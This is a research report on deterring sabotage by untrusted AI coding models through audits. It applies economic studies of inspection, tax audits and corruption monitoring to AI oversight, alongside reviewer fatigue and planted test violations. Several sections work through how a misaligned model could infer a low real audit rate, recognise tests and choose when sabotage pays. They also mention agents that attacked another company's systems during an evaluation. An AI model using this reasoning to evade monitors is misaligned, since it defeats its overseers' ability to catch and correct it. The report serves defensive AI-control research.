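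The inspectors recommended giving the calendar only to the state, local and tribal agencies that run the monitors and to their laboratories, and the EPA agreed. Factories could then no longer look it up online. But if Zou is right about local governments, some of those with a motive to game the calendar will still have it. An AI overseer should likewise keep the audit draw from any system that shares information with the untrusted model.

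### When it helps to say where the audits are

An overseer with too few audits to deter violations everywhere may do better by revealing where they fall. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether teachers should tell pupils exactly what a test will cover, and compares this to telling drivers where police are posted. If drivers don't know where the police are, they face the same modest risk everywhere. If they do know, they slow down near the police and speed elsewhere.

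Keeping the audit rate secret works better if a modest risk of being caught everywhere is enough to deter violations. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that secrecy is better when police are abundant or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, because drivers then obey the law everywhere. When obeying is burdensome, incentives need to be concentrated. For pupils who find learning hard, it is therefore better to announce exactly what the test requires, since they would otherwise learn less.

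For the coding company, audits are "abundant" if they cover more than the threshold share of changes. With 260 audits a week for 1,000 changes, the company should keep secret which changes it will audit, so that the threat of an audit deters sabotage in all of them. With only 200 audits, it does better to announce a group of slightly fewer than 800 changes, as before, and keep secret only which changes in that group it will audit. Announcing the exact 200 changes, the equivalent of Lazear's known police positions, would hardly help, because the AI model would sabotage the other 800.

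The gain and loss from a violation matter as much as the number of reviewers. If the model's loss from being caught were 1 instead of 4, the threshold would be 62.5%, and 260 audits would no longer deter any violations if they were spread evenly. They could still protect about 415 changes if they were concentrated on a named group.

Police also concentrate their efforts in certain periods. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that intermittent heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy under a variety of police objectives, and they find support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. These crackdowns are public, so drivers know when one is under way. The coding company could choose some weeks at random, announce that it will audit above the threshold rate during them, and give the untrusted model only harmless work in the other weeks.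 Otherwise, the model would also learn from the announcement when sabotage was safe.

### How people responded to announced audits

The best evidence that announcing audits can deter people comes from a field experiment in Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, villagers heard before construction began that the agency was certain to audit their project.

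Olken's own engineers, rather than the auditors, measured the result. They dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. The difference between what a village claimed to have spent and what the road should have cost was 27.7% in villages without the announcement and 19.2% in villages with it. In one analysis, the effect on roads is 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.5, and is not statistically significant. When culverts and other side projects are included, the announcement reduces the difference by about 9 points in every analysis.

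The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the savings. A few months into construction, auditors visited one village in each subdistrict, mainly to prove that the announcement was serious. These villages did not differ significantly from the others, which auditors visited only after Olken's engineers had finished measuring. If the audits had worked by making officials correct their mistakes, the villages visited early should have done better. An abstract of the working paper, also called *Monitoring Corruption*, attributes the savings to *announcing* a higher probability of an audit and calls the audits cost-effective.

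But the experiment raised the actual audit rate as well as the announced one, and the early visits gave further evidence that the audits would happen. The overseer was both committed to the audits and believed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the announcement alone. It also raised the rate from 4% to 100%, so it provides little evidence about a random rate of 25%.

Nearly a fifth of spending was still unaccounted for even when everyone expected an audit. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but usually a breach of procedure, such as missing receipts, which would not support a prosecution. Announcing a high p does little if pd is low or the penalty for being caught is small. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose, the estimated share of missing money in audited villages was only about 6%.

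In villages that expected audits, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives. The auditors did not check who had worked on the roads, so officials may have replaced some of the theft that auditors looked for with this favoritism. A model that knew what reviewers examine could likewise switch to misbehavior that they don't examine. An overseer can announce how often it audits without describing what the audits cover.

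Danish tax letters provide better evidence about the effect of the announced rate. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which taxpayers received letters threatening an audit with a stated probability. The letters raised self-reported income, and a higher stated probability raised it more, so recipients responded to the rate and not only to a reminder that audits exist. The experiment followed a random sample of 42,784 taxpayers in 2007 and 2008, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*.

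People who had been audited also reported substantially more income afterwards. Kleven and colleagues infer that the experience raised their estimate of the chance of detection, so taxpayers learned from audits as well as from letters. The letters could have only a limited effect, because employers and banks report much of people's income directly, which makes it hard to hide. Similarly, if automatic logs already exposed certain kinds of sabotage by a coding model, the announced audit rate would matter only for the other kinds.

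It is uncertain how far a model's beliefs would move in the same way. A tax office visibly audits people every year, and few people who receive its letters will work out whether it has the resources to follow through. A capable model might work this out, and might also consider whether the message is a test. The Danish results support the claim that a higher announced audit rate deters more if it is believed, but they do not show how an overseer could make a model believe it.

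### The case for saying nothing

Keeping the audit rate secret creates uncertainty, but that uncertainty does not itself deter a single violation by a model that maximises its expected payoff, because the payoff depends only on the average rate the model expects. A model that is sure of 25% and one that thinks 0% and 50% equally likely are both exactly at the threshold. Over many steps, as in the ten-step plan, uncertainty makes sabotage more attractive. Uncertainty would help deter a model that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but an overseer can't rely on this argument for secrecy without knowing how the model treats risk.

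Keeping the audit rate secret has a clearer advantage when the model overestimates it. Suppose the company audits 10% of changes and the model assumes 40%. The company then deters all sabotage while spending 1 per change on audits. If it announced the true rate, the model's expected payoff from a violation would be 0.6, and it would start to sabotage.

This advantage is fragile because silence can also reveal a low rate. If companies with high audit rates can prove them and do so, the model will infer that a silent company has a low rate, just as the dean in the evidence games thinks less of departments that show no evidence. Silence hides a low rate best if the overseer never discusses its rate, whether high or low, but then the overseer can't correct a model that underestimates a high rate.

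A false announcement avoids that inference, but it is a bluff. If the bluff fails, the harm may extend to later announcements, because a model that discovers one false audit rate has reason to doubt the next, even if the overseer has made a binding commitment to it.

### Choosing whether to announce

The choice depends on the true rate and on what the model would expect if the overseer said nothing.

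| | Model would expect less than p* | Model would expect p* or more |
|---|---|---|
| **True rate is above p*** | Announce it and supply evidence | Announcing is safe but adds little |
| **True rate is below p*** | Raise the rate, or concentrate audits on a named group | Say nothing, and raise the rate before the model learns the truth |

An announcement is most valuable in the top left, where the overseer already runs enough audits but gets no deterrence from them. The announced rate also needs to exceed 25% by some margin, because the model may doubt the announcement. If the model expects 10% without an announcement and the company announces 26%, the model has to be about 94% confident that the announcement is true for its average expected rate to reach 25%. If the company announces 40% and keeps to it, 50% confidence is enough, but auditing costs 4 per change instead of 2.6.

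The table is hard to use because the overseer knows neither p* nor the model's estimate with any precision. Suppose the company audits 26% of changes and could be facing either of two models. One would lose 4 from being caught and assumes that the company audits almost nothing. Announcing the 26% rate would deter it. The other would lose only 1 and assumes that the company audits 70%. Its threshold is 62.5%, so it would learn from the same announcement that sabotage is worth the risk.

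The company has to judge whether the model is more likely to guess the audit rate too low or too high. A capable model that understands the overseer's incentives will more often guess too low, because the overseer saves money by leaving changes unread and is tempted to cut audits when they find nothing. An overseer that audits above its best estimate of p* should therefore usually announce the rate but keep secret which changes will be audited. An overseer that audits below p* should not treat the model's ignorance of the rate as a substitute for audits, because it can't control how long that ignorance will last.

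## What a model can learn about the real audit rate

An overseer that announces one audit rate and runs another depends on the model not finding out the real rate. A capable model may be able to infer it without a leak, using published work on audits, what happened in earlier episodes, and how many audits the overseer has the resources to run. The same evidence can also lead a model to doubt a true announcement.

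### What the model has read

Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which may include audit policies, safety reports and accounts of past incidents. A policy gives the rate that an overseer intended. An incident report may show, for example, that a check required by the policy never took place. But either may be out of date or describe a different overseer. If the coding company hired more reviewers after the model's training ended, the model will underestimate the audit rate unless someone tells it about the change.

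Graber describes agents that read a benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had solved each task. The published scorer did check this, but the company running the evaluation used its own version, which did not. Expecting a check did not make these agents behave better, so the case is evidence only about where their expectations came from.

Published assessments of oversight also give a model mixed evidence about detection. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for AISI and identified more than twenty ways oversight of AI systems could get worse. Taylor's informal view, however, is that people can usually catch today's AIs deliberately doing bad things. A model that had read both would have some reason to expect a high detection rate now and a lower one later. Neither source gives information about how often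 a particular company audits.

A reassuring safety report can weaken deterrence too. If a company publicly reports that months of testing found nothing wrong, a misaligned model that behaved well throughout those tests has reason to think the company now trusts it too much to audit it.

### What happened in earlier episodes

A model is first checked during training. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that training by reward turns "do not do X" into "doing X costs something if noticed". Developers can score only behaviour that they observe, so a model that complies only when someone might be watching earns the same scores as one that always complies. The argument is conceptual, not experimental. If it is right, training gives the model a reason to care about the audit rate but a poor basis for estimating it, because every episode that affected its training was scored.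 A model that expected the same in deployment would overestimate the audit rate, while one that could tell deployment from training would ignore this experience.

A model may learn more about the real audit rate from experience after training. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a firm that does not know whether its inspector has enough capacity to do its job. A constrained inspector audits at a low, fixed rate, while a functioning one can audit more often by trying harder. The firm sees whether it is audited, and each time it is not, it becomes more confident that the inspector is constrained. The audit rate that would deter the firm in a single period has the same formula as p*.

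Suppose the coding company announces an audit rate of 40% and keeps to it. The model assigns a 10% probability to the company being short of reviewers and really auditing only 5% of changes, so it expects a rate of 36.5%, well above the threshold of 25%. Each unaudited change multiplies the odds of a shortage by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. After five unaudited changes in a row, the model puts the probability of a shortage at 53% and expects a rate of only about 22%. If it considers one change at a time, it will now attempt a violation, even though the real rate is still 40%.

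Lukyanov calls a similar situation a capacity trap, in which the inspector makes its maximum effort and the firm still violates. He proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run of missing audits leads to the trap, but not that such a run must occur. When the firm cares a great deal about the future, the run his proof requires can be extremely long.

In the coding example, a company that audits 40% of changes has about an 8% chance of leaving any given run of five changes unaudited. One completed audit after such a run divides the odds of a shortage by eight and brings the expected rate back to about 36%. An overseer that audits often will therefore soon convince the model that it does, if the model can see the audits.

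The audit rate a model expects also depends on how severe a shortage it fears. Lukyanov compares inspectors with the same average audit rate and finds that the expected rate stays higher during a run of missing audits if the constrained rate is higher. Suppose the model thought that a company short of reviewers would still audit 20% of changes, and that the usual rate was 38.3%, which keeps the average at 36.5%. The expected rate would then fall below 25% after thirteen unaudited changes in a row, instead of five. The company could therefore gain more from protecting a minimum number of audits when reviewers are short than from doing extra audits at other times.

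What an AI model can learn about the real audit rate depends on what the overseer lets it see. A copy with no memory of earlier episodes can learn from them only if it has access to a record. An overseer that keeps to its announced rate should generally want the model to see how many audits took place, but not early enough to tell which of its current changes will be audited. An overseer that skips audits would prefer to show nothing, so a model that sees no record might infer that audits are being skipped.

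A model may also learn from what happens to other agents. Suppose it cannot see audits but knows that other copies committed violations and went unpunished. If an audit detects a violation 80% of the time, a violation goes undetected 68% of the time when the company audits 40% of changes and 96% of the time when it audits 5%. If the model starts from the same beliefs as before, six unpunished violations are enough to bring its expected audit rate below 25%.

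Agents that communicate can see one another's unpunished violations. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an evaluation at OpenAI shared an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A minority attacked for thirty hours before most of the others joined within a day. Agents that joined late could see that earlier attackers were still running. But Graber attributes the surge to discoveries that everyone on the board could read, not to attackers encouraging one another. The incident is not a measure of how much unpunished violations weaken deterrence, but it is a good reason for an overseer to act visibly on the first one it finds.

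### What the overseer can afford

The company's reviewers can read 50 changes each working day, which was 25% of the total when the model wrote 1,000 changes a week, or 200 a day. If the company gives the model enough work to write 1,000 changes a day but hires no more reviewers, they can read at most 5% of the changes, so an announced audit rate of 25% cannot be true. The model can work this out from just the reviewers' daily capacity and its own daily output, and it may already have the second number.

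| Changes per day | Highest possible audit rate | Model's expected payoff from a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 0 |
| 400 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 0.9 |

The company may never have meant to deceive anyone. Its announcement was accurate at first and became false as output grew. Many overseers could face this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents that generate large numbers of intermediate actions and outputs, faster than the users overseeing them can meaningfully review.

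The calculation gives only an upper limit on the audit rate, and that limit could be too low if the calculation leaves out some reviewers. Suppose a trusted model reads another 200 changes a day, which brings the total to 250 and makes the announced 25% true. If the trusted model finds 30% of violations, compared with 80% for the human reviewers, the average detection rate falls to 0.4 and the deterrence threshold rises to 50%. The untrusted model would then be right to conclude that a violation is worth attempting, even though it was wrong to call the announcement false.

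Predicting whether the overseer will *use* its capacity is harder. The model has to estimate what an audit costs the company, how much harm it would prevent and how much the company trusts the model. Saig and colleagues' argument for ever rarer inspections doesn't directly apply, because it relies on paying more for good results and a company doesn't pay its own coding model. A model that reasons only from costs can also underestimate the audit rate. In the Leipzig experiment, inspectors checked more often than was in their own interest when punishments were high.

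The argument that deterrence undermines itself requires even more of the model, which has to believe that the company will skip audits *because* the company believes the model is behaving well. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build a framework that allows for such beliefs about beliefs, but they say that nobody yet knows whether present AI agents have sophisticated ones. They add that future systems might think more strategically than humans. Overseers should therefore expect a model to notice a shortage of reviewers well before they can be sure that it reasons about their expectations.

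### How often models recognise tests

Researchers have mostly studied a different ability, recognising a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The collection contained 413 evaluation records and 333 real ones, including ordinary chats and longer tasks in which an AI system used tools. The researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another.

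They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since then may do better still.

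Li and colleagues built on an earlier benchmark by Needham and co-authors (2025), which had 1,000 records from 61 sources. They report that the best of the nine models in that study scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks that involved tools. Scores are hard to compare because they depend heavily on which records are chosen. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores was explained by which model had written the real conversations, when ideally none would be.

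Models also often mistake real work for a test. In one experiment, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers labelled the sessions as tests. This mistake could help an overseer, since a misaligned model that thinks it is being tested has a reason to behave well. But asking the models whether a session was a test may itself have led them to suspect one.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked about it is unlikely to do so on its own. The bound also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has verified, and a misaligned model might deliberately understate its ability to recognise tests.

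The text models write as they work gives a lower bound on how often they notice they're being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public report on the model's capabilities and safety, the model mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time, although they may have noticed more often than that.

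Taylor and colleagues report that some models recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, which already threatens the validity of some audits for misalignment. These audits examine a whole model before its release, not single outputs. The researchers recommend evaluations that look more like real use.

### Why recognising a test is not estimating a rate

A model recognises a test by classifying the task in front of it, but to estimate an audit rate it has to judge how often the overseer will check work that looks ordinary. It could be very good at one and very bad at the other. If the company picks real changes to audit only after the model has submitted them, the model can't see any sign of an audit while it is writing, but it may still know that the reviewers can read only 5% of its work.

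Test recognition is also less informative when tests are rare. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of tests and wrongly labels 20% of real tasks as tests. A task it labels as a test has an 80% chance of being one if half of all tasks are tests, but only about a 4% chance if one in a hundred is. The high scores on a benchmark where more than half the records are tests therefore do not mean that a model could be confident in its test labels in everyday use.

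*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that random audits give a reliable estimate of the violation rate only if the model cannot tell beforehand which outputs will be checked. It does not establish that any real model exploits such knowledge on its own. A model that knows only the overall audit rate cannot single out the unaudited outputs, but it can still decide that the rate is too low to deter it.

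No published study appears to measure how well AI models estimate an audit rate. Related studies treat oversight as either present or absent. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) models how an AI system updates its belief that someone is monitoring its written reasoning, using Bayes' rule after each observation. This belief is about whether the monitoring exists, not how much of the reasoning anyone reads. The paper also warns that such a belief need not change what the system does or appear in what it writes.

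The experiment in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it never gave models a monitoring rate, such as one response in four, that they could believe or doubt. The researchers told some models that people at a university were observing, recording and evaluating their responses. They told others that they were in a closed sandbox where nobody was doing so. They told another group that university researchers were the intended audience but were not actively observing.

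An overseer could test directly whether a model believes an announced audit rate. It could give the model the same coding task with different announced rates, and with different facts about how many reviewers there are and how much they can read, then ask how likely an audit is. If the model's estimates followed the announced rate even when there were too few reviewers to achieve it, the model would be trusting the announcement without checking it. The model might not answer honestly, so the overseer should also check whether its behaviour changes with the announced rate, as the Danish tax experiment did with its letters. The results would apply mainly to the model tested, since a more capable successor might calculate that the announced rate was impossible even if this one did not.

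### Why a model might doubt a true announcement

The same reasoning that exposes a bluff can lead a model to disbelieve an honest overseer. If the company has hired more reviewers but the model still thinks there are only enough for 50 changes a day, the model will take an accurate 25% for a lie. The company should then tell the model what it doesn't know, such as the number of reviewers, because repeating the announcement adds nothing. An announcement that is easy to make is weak evidence, since a company that skipped its audits would want to make the same one.

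Models may also have good reason to distrust statements about monitoring in particular. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* told one group of models that nobody was recording their responses, which cannot have been true because the experiment compared those responses. The false statement was meant to show how models behave when they think they are alone. But later models may read about experiments like this one in their training data. When an overseer then truthfully tells them how much it audits, they have a documented example of people saying false things about monitoring.

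How much such experiments weaken deterrence depends on how a model generalises from them. If the model thinks one in ten statements about audits is false, and expects no audits when a statement is false, the company has to audit about 28% of changes instead of 25%, which costs an extra 0.3 per change. If the model decides that people say whatever will produce the behaviour they want to study, no announced rate will deter it.

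Honesty towards AI systems would help with this, and a company can be honest without revealing everything. It can refuse to say which changes it will audit, or whether a task is a test. The tests that Chen and colleagues propose depend on the model being unsure whether a task is real, so nobody has to tell it that the task is real. A company could therefore make it a rule never to make false statements to a model about audits or monitoring, even in a test, and to say nothing where the truth would spoil the test.

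Under such a rule, the company could no longer tell a model that nobody was watching in order to see what it would do, which might be one of the better ways to expose a misaligned model. It could partly make up for this by running tests that don't mention monitoring, though a model may behave differently when nobody has told it that it is alone. Being believed is probably more useful than the deceptive tests to a company that relies on deterrence, but perhaps less useful to one whose audits would be too rare to deter the model anyway.

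Economic theory offers little guidance on this choice because it usually assumes the overseer is honest. Bergemann and colleagues design rules that give an AI agent a reason to report truthfully, and they assume that the designer has committed to those rules and that the agent can rely on them. But a model can't easily check whether its overseer has a rule against lying. It may also have read false statements from many other organisations, and unless it can tell whose statements were true, one company's good record won't distinguish that company from the others.

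## Why reviewers skip checks and how to keep them checking

An overseer can keep to its announced audit rate, convince the model that it does, and still deter very little, because it usually relies on reviewers to read the outputs. A reviewer who is overloaded, or who no longer expects to find anything, may approve an output without looking at it. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call oversight nominal when it looks like supervision but leaves people without the means to act. Similarly, this report calls an audit *nominal* when the reviewer approves the output without examining it.

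### What nominal audits do to the threshold

A nominal audit lowers d and leaves p unchanged. Suppose the coding company sends a quarter of its changes to reviewers who find 80% of violations when they read a change but approve half of the changes unread. The company's records still show 250 audits a week, so p is 25%. But the real detection rate, d, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which doubles the deterrence threshold to 50%.

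At the actual audit rate of 25%, the model's expected payoff from a violation is now 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The company could restore deterrence by auditing half of all changes, which would cost 5 per change instead of 2.5. That works only if the extra load doesn't lead the reviewers to read even less. If they read a quarter of what they receive, d falls to the floor of 0.2, and the company would have to send them every change.

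Nominal audits also distort the estimate of how often the model misbehaves. If 250 audits in a week are all real and all clean, the violation rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. If half of them were nominal, the limit rises to about 3%, which means up to thirty violations a week instead of fifteen.

Audit reports don't show whether reviewers are skipping checks. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* points out that different levels of monitoring can produce identical detection figures. Reviewers find two violations a week on average if 1% of changes contain violations and they read everything they receive, or if 2% do and they read half. A manager would rather believe the first explanation, but can't tell which is true from the two reported violations alone.

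### Review under a growing load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output. The study covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

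| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

In the terms used for the coding company, p fell from 89% to 68%. The change in d, the detection rate, is harder to see, but among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. If the coding company's detection rate fell in the same proportion, from 0.8 to about 0.56, its deterrence threshold would rise from 25% to about 35%.

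A silent approval does not prove that an audit was nominal, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add. There is also some evidence against nominal review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. But reversals reveal only mistakes that someone notices, so unnoticed sabotage would not raise this figure.

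The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and pushed them to use the tools, so its reviewers' workload probably grew faster than most. The decline in human review was also partly the company's choice. Late in the period, it began keeping pace by sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, bypassing its human reviewers. It measured success by merged pull requests per engineer, which did not reflect the decline in review. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output.

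### Rare targets and tired reviewers

More time would not solve the whole problem. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Sabotage by a deterred model would be very rare. The effect may differ in size for code review, but overseers should still be suspicious of any detection rate measured when faults are common. Suppose reviewers find 90% of faults in a training session where half of the changes are faulty, but only 50% when one change in a thousand is faulty. The threshold calculated from the training session would be 22%, but the real threshold would be 40%.

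Habit makes reviewers more likely to skip checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It reports that even experienced developers take shortcuts with coding agents, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Both shortcuts rely on trusting the model, so they are poor habits for someone checking for sabotage. The paper also applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in on the rare occasions when they must.

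*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that collects other people's findings, and it doesn't estimate how much any of this lowers detection. Dell'Acqua's field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, offers firmer support. In it, 181 professional recruiters assessed nearly 8,000 résumés with help from AI systems of different quality. *Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) likewise found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

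This is a reason for the coding company to have reviewers judge a change themselves before they see a trusted model's assessment of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating reviewers to protect their attention and building deliberate pauses into their tools. These measures make it easier for reviewers to pay attention but give them no reason to.

### What it costs to pay for attention

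Reviewers have the same incentive to skip checks that the overseer has to skip audits. The company pays the reviewer 10 for each audit report. Reading a change carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at 4, and approving it unread takes none. If the model never commits a violation, the report looks the same either way, so the reviewer gains 4 for every change left unread.

Paying reviewers for good results is expensive when violations are rare. Suppose the company eventually learns whether each change was sound and pays the reviewer extra for every audited change that was. If 1.25% of changes contain a violation and a careful reading finds 80% of them, reading a change raises the chance of a sound result by one percentage point. To make that worth 4 to the reviewer, the company has to pay 400 per sound change, and it has to pay on nearly every audit, since nearly every change is sound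 whether or not anyone reads it. If violations become ten times rarer, the payment rises to 4,000.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection can become quite high, especially as AI improves. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists rational responses for a firm, including doing without the human check and choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Neither would suit an overseer worried about sabotage. An AI that makes more honest mistakes gives reviewers more to find, but those mistakes also do harm.

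Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the accuracy of the finished work, and workers care only about their average earnings, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. Under more elaborate schemes that base pay only on accuracy, the payment needed still grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. The result covers random spot checks and schemes that pay reviewers for agreeing with one another.

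The company could instead pay reviewers a bonus for each real violation they find, which costs less on average. At a violation rate of 1.25%, a bonus of 400 per catch makes reading worthwhile for the reviewer and costs the company an average of 4 per audit. But the company wants a violation rate of zero, and at that rate no bonus is large enough to make reading worthwhile, because nobody ever earns it.

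### Planting violations for reviewers to find

The remedy is to plant occasional violations for reviewers to find. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when monitoring is costly and only the monitor knows what it revealed. The contract relies on virtual enforcement, in which people behave as desired almost all the time instead of always. An employer can occasionally arrange a violation in secret and pay the monitor for reporting it, and the monitor can't tell when this has happened without looking.

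An AI overseer can test reviewers more easily than an employer can, because it doesn't have to ask the untrusted model to misbehave. A person or a trusted model can write a change with a deliberate fault and slip it into the reviewers' queue. The company knows which changes these are, so it can remove them before they reach the product, even if the reviewer misses the fault.

Let s be the share of changes in the audit queue that contain a planted violation, B the bonus for finding one, and k the reviewer's cost of reading a change carefully. Reading is worthwhile when

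sdB ≥ k

This condition does not depend on the untrusted model's behaviour. With s = 5%, d = 0.8 and k = 4, the bonus has to be at least 100. Suppose the company sets it at 125 and cuts the flat fee per report from 10 to 5. A reviewer who reads every change then earns 5 in fees and an average of 5 in bonuses per report, minus effort worth 4, which leaves 6, compared with 5 for a reviewer who reads nothing. The company still pays an average of 10 per audit when the reviewer reads every change.

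To audit 250 real changes a week, the company needs about 263 changes in the queue, including about 13 planted violations. If planted violations cost 20 each to prepare and 10 each to review, they add about 395 a week. Doubling the audits to make up for reviewers who read only half of them would add 2,500 a week.

| Planting rate (s) | Planted violations a week | Smallest bonus that works | Added cost a week |
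|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 500 | 76 |
| 5% | 13 | 100 | 395 |
| 10% | 28 | 50 | 833 |

A risk-averse reviewer will value a rare bonus of 500 at less than its expected value, so the lowest rate may not be the cheapest, even though it looks that way. Violations would also stay very rare in the queue at that rate, so the low-prevalence effect would lead reviewers to miss a larger share of them.

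The bonus has to require the reviewer to show where the fault is. Otherwise a reviewer could flag every change unread and collect 125 for each planted violation. That would bring in 6.25 per change on top of the fee, more than honest reading does.

Yin and colleagues analyse a scheme of this kind, with reviewers who choose how hard to look instead of either reading a change or ignoring it. In their simplest case, the detection rate equals the reviewer's effort, effort e costs e²/2, and reviewers care only about average earnings. The reviewer then chooses

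d = sB

A planting rate of 5% and a bonus of 16 give a detection rate of 0.8 when the burden of full effort is half a unit on the same scale as the bonus. If the company halves the planting rate to save money and keeps the bonus the same, the detection rate falls to 0.4, the deterrence threshold doubles to 50%, and nothing in the audit log would show these changes.

### Making planted violations work

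Planting violations only works if reviewers can't recognise the planted ones by some feature unrelated to the fault. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in quantity but may produce unnatural errors, or reusing real mistakes that someone has already corrected. An overseer may have plenty of old bugs to reuse but few or no known cases of sabotage, so it will have to invent most of its planted violations. Reviewers may then become good at finding the faults the overseer thought of, which may differ from those a misaligned model would introduce.

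Planted violations also let the company measure d directly for the kinds of fault it plants. If it plants 13 a week, reviewers who read every change will find at least ten in about three weeks out of four, while reviewers who read only half of the changes will do so in fewer than one week in a hundred. This measure is much less ambiguous than ordinary detection figures because the company knows how many violations it planted. It also reflects everyday conditions, including the boredom and backlog that reviewers face with real changes.

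Once reviewers are in the habit of reading carefully, the company might be tempted to save money by no longer planting violations, but it would have trouble hiding this from them. At a 5% planting rate, careful reviewers together collect about ten bonuses a week, so after a week without any they would realize that something had changed. The untrusted model gets no such signal when the company skips an audit. Someone other than the reviewers has to keep the list of planted violations, and the company must exclude planted violations when it estimates how often the untrusted model misbehaves.

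It is less certain how real reviewers would respond. Yin and colleagues report that their method produces equally precise estimates for about 80% less money on survey data and about 70% less on protein data. But their reviewers are simulated and follow the formula, so these experiments test the statistics without showing how people would behave. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied how often an employer monitored real employees. A significant fraction cheated more when monitoring was rarer, as theory predicts. A substantial proportion did not respond to the monitoring rate, and the difference was related to how well people felt their employer treated them. Some reviewers would therefore read carefully without planted violations, and a company that made them feel trapped could lose some of that goodwill. It should at least tell them that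 it plants violations. Yin and colleagues' scheme already assumes that reviewers know the planting rate and the bonus, since a bonus can't motivate reviewers who don't know about it.

An overseer can also have a second reviewer repeat some of the audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this over two years with industrial plants in India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2012). Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a random share of their readings repeated. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made all three changes together, the experiment can't show how much the repeated readings achieved alone.

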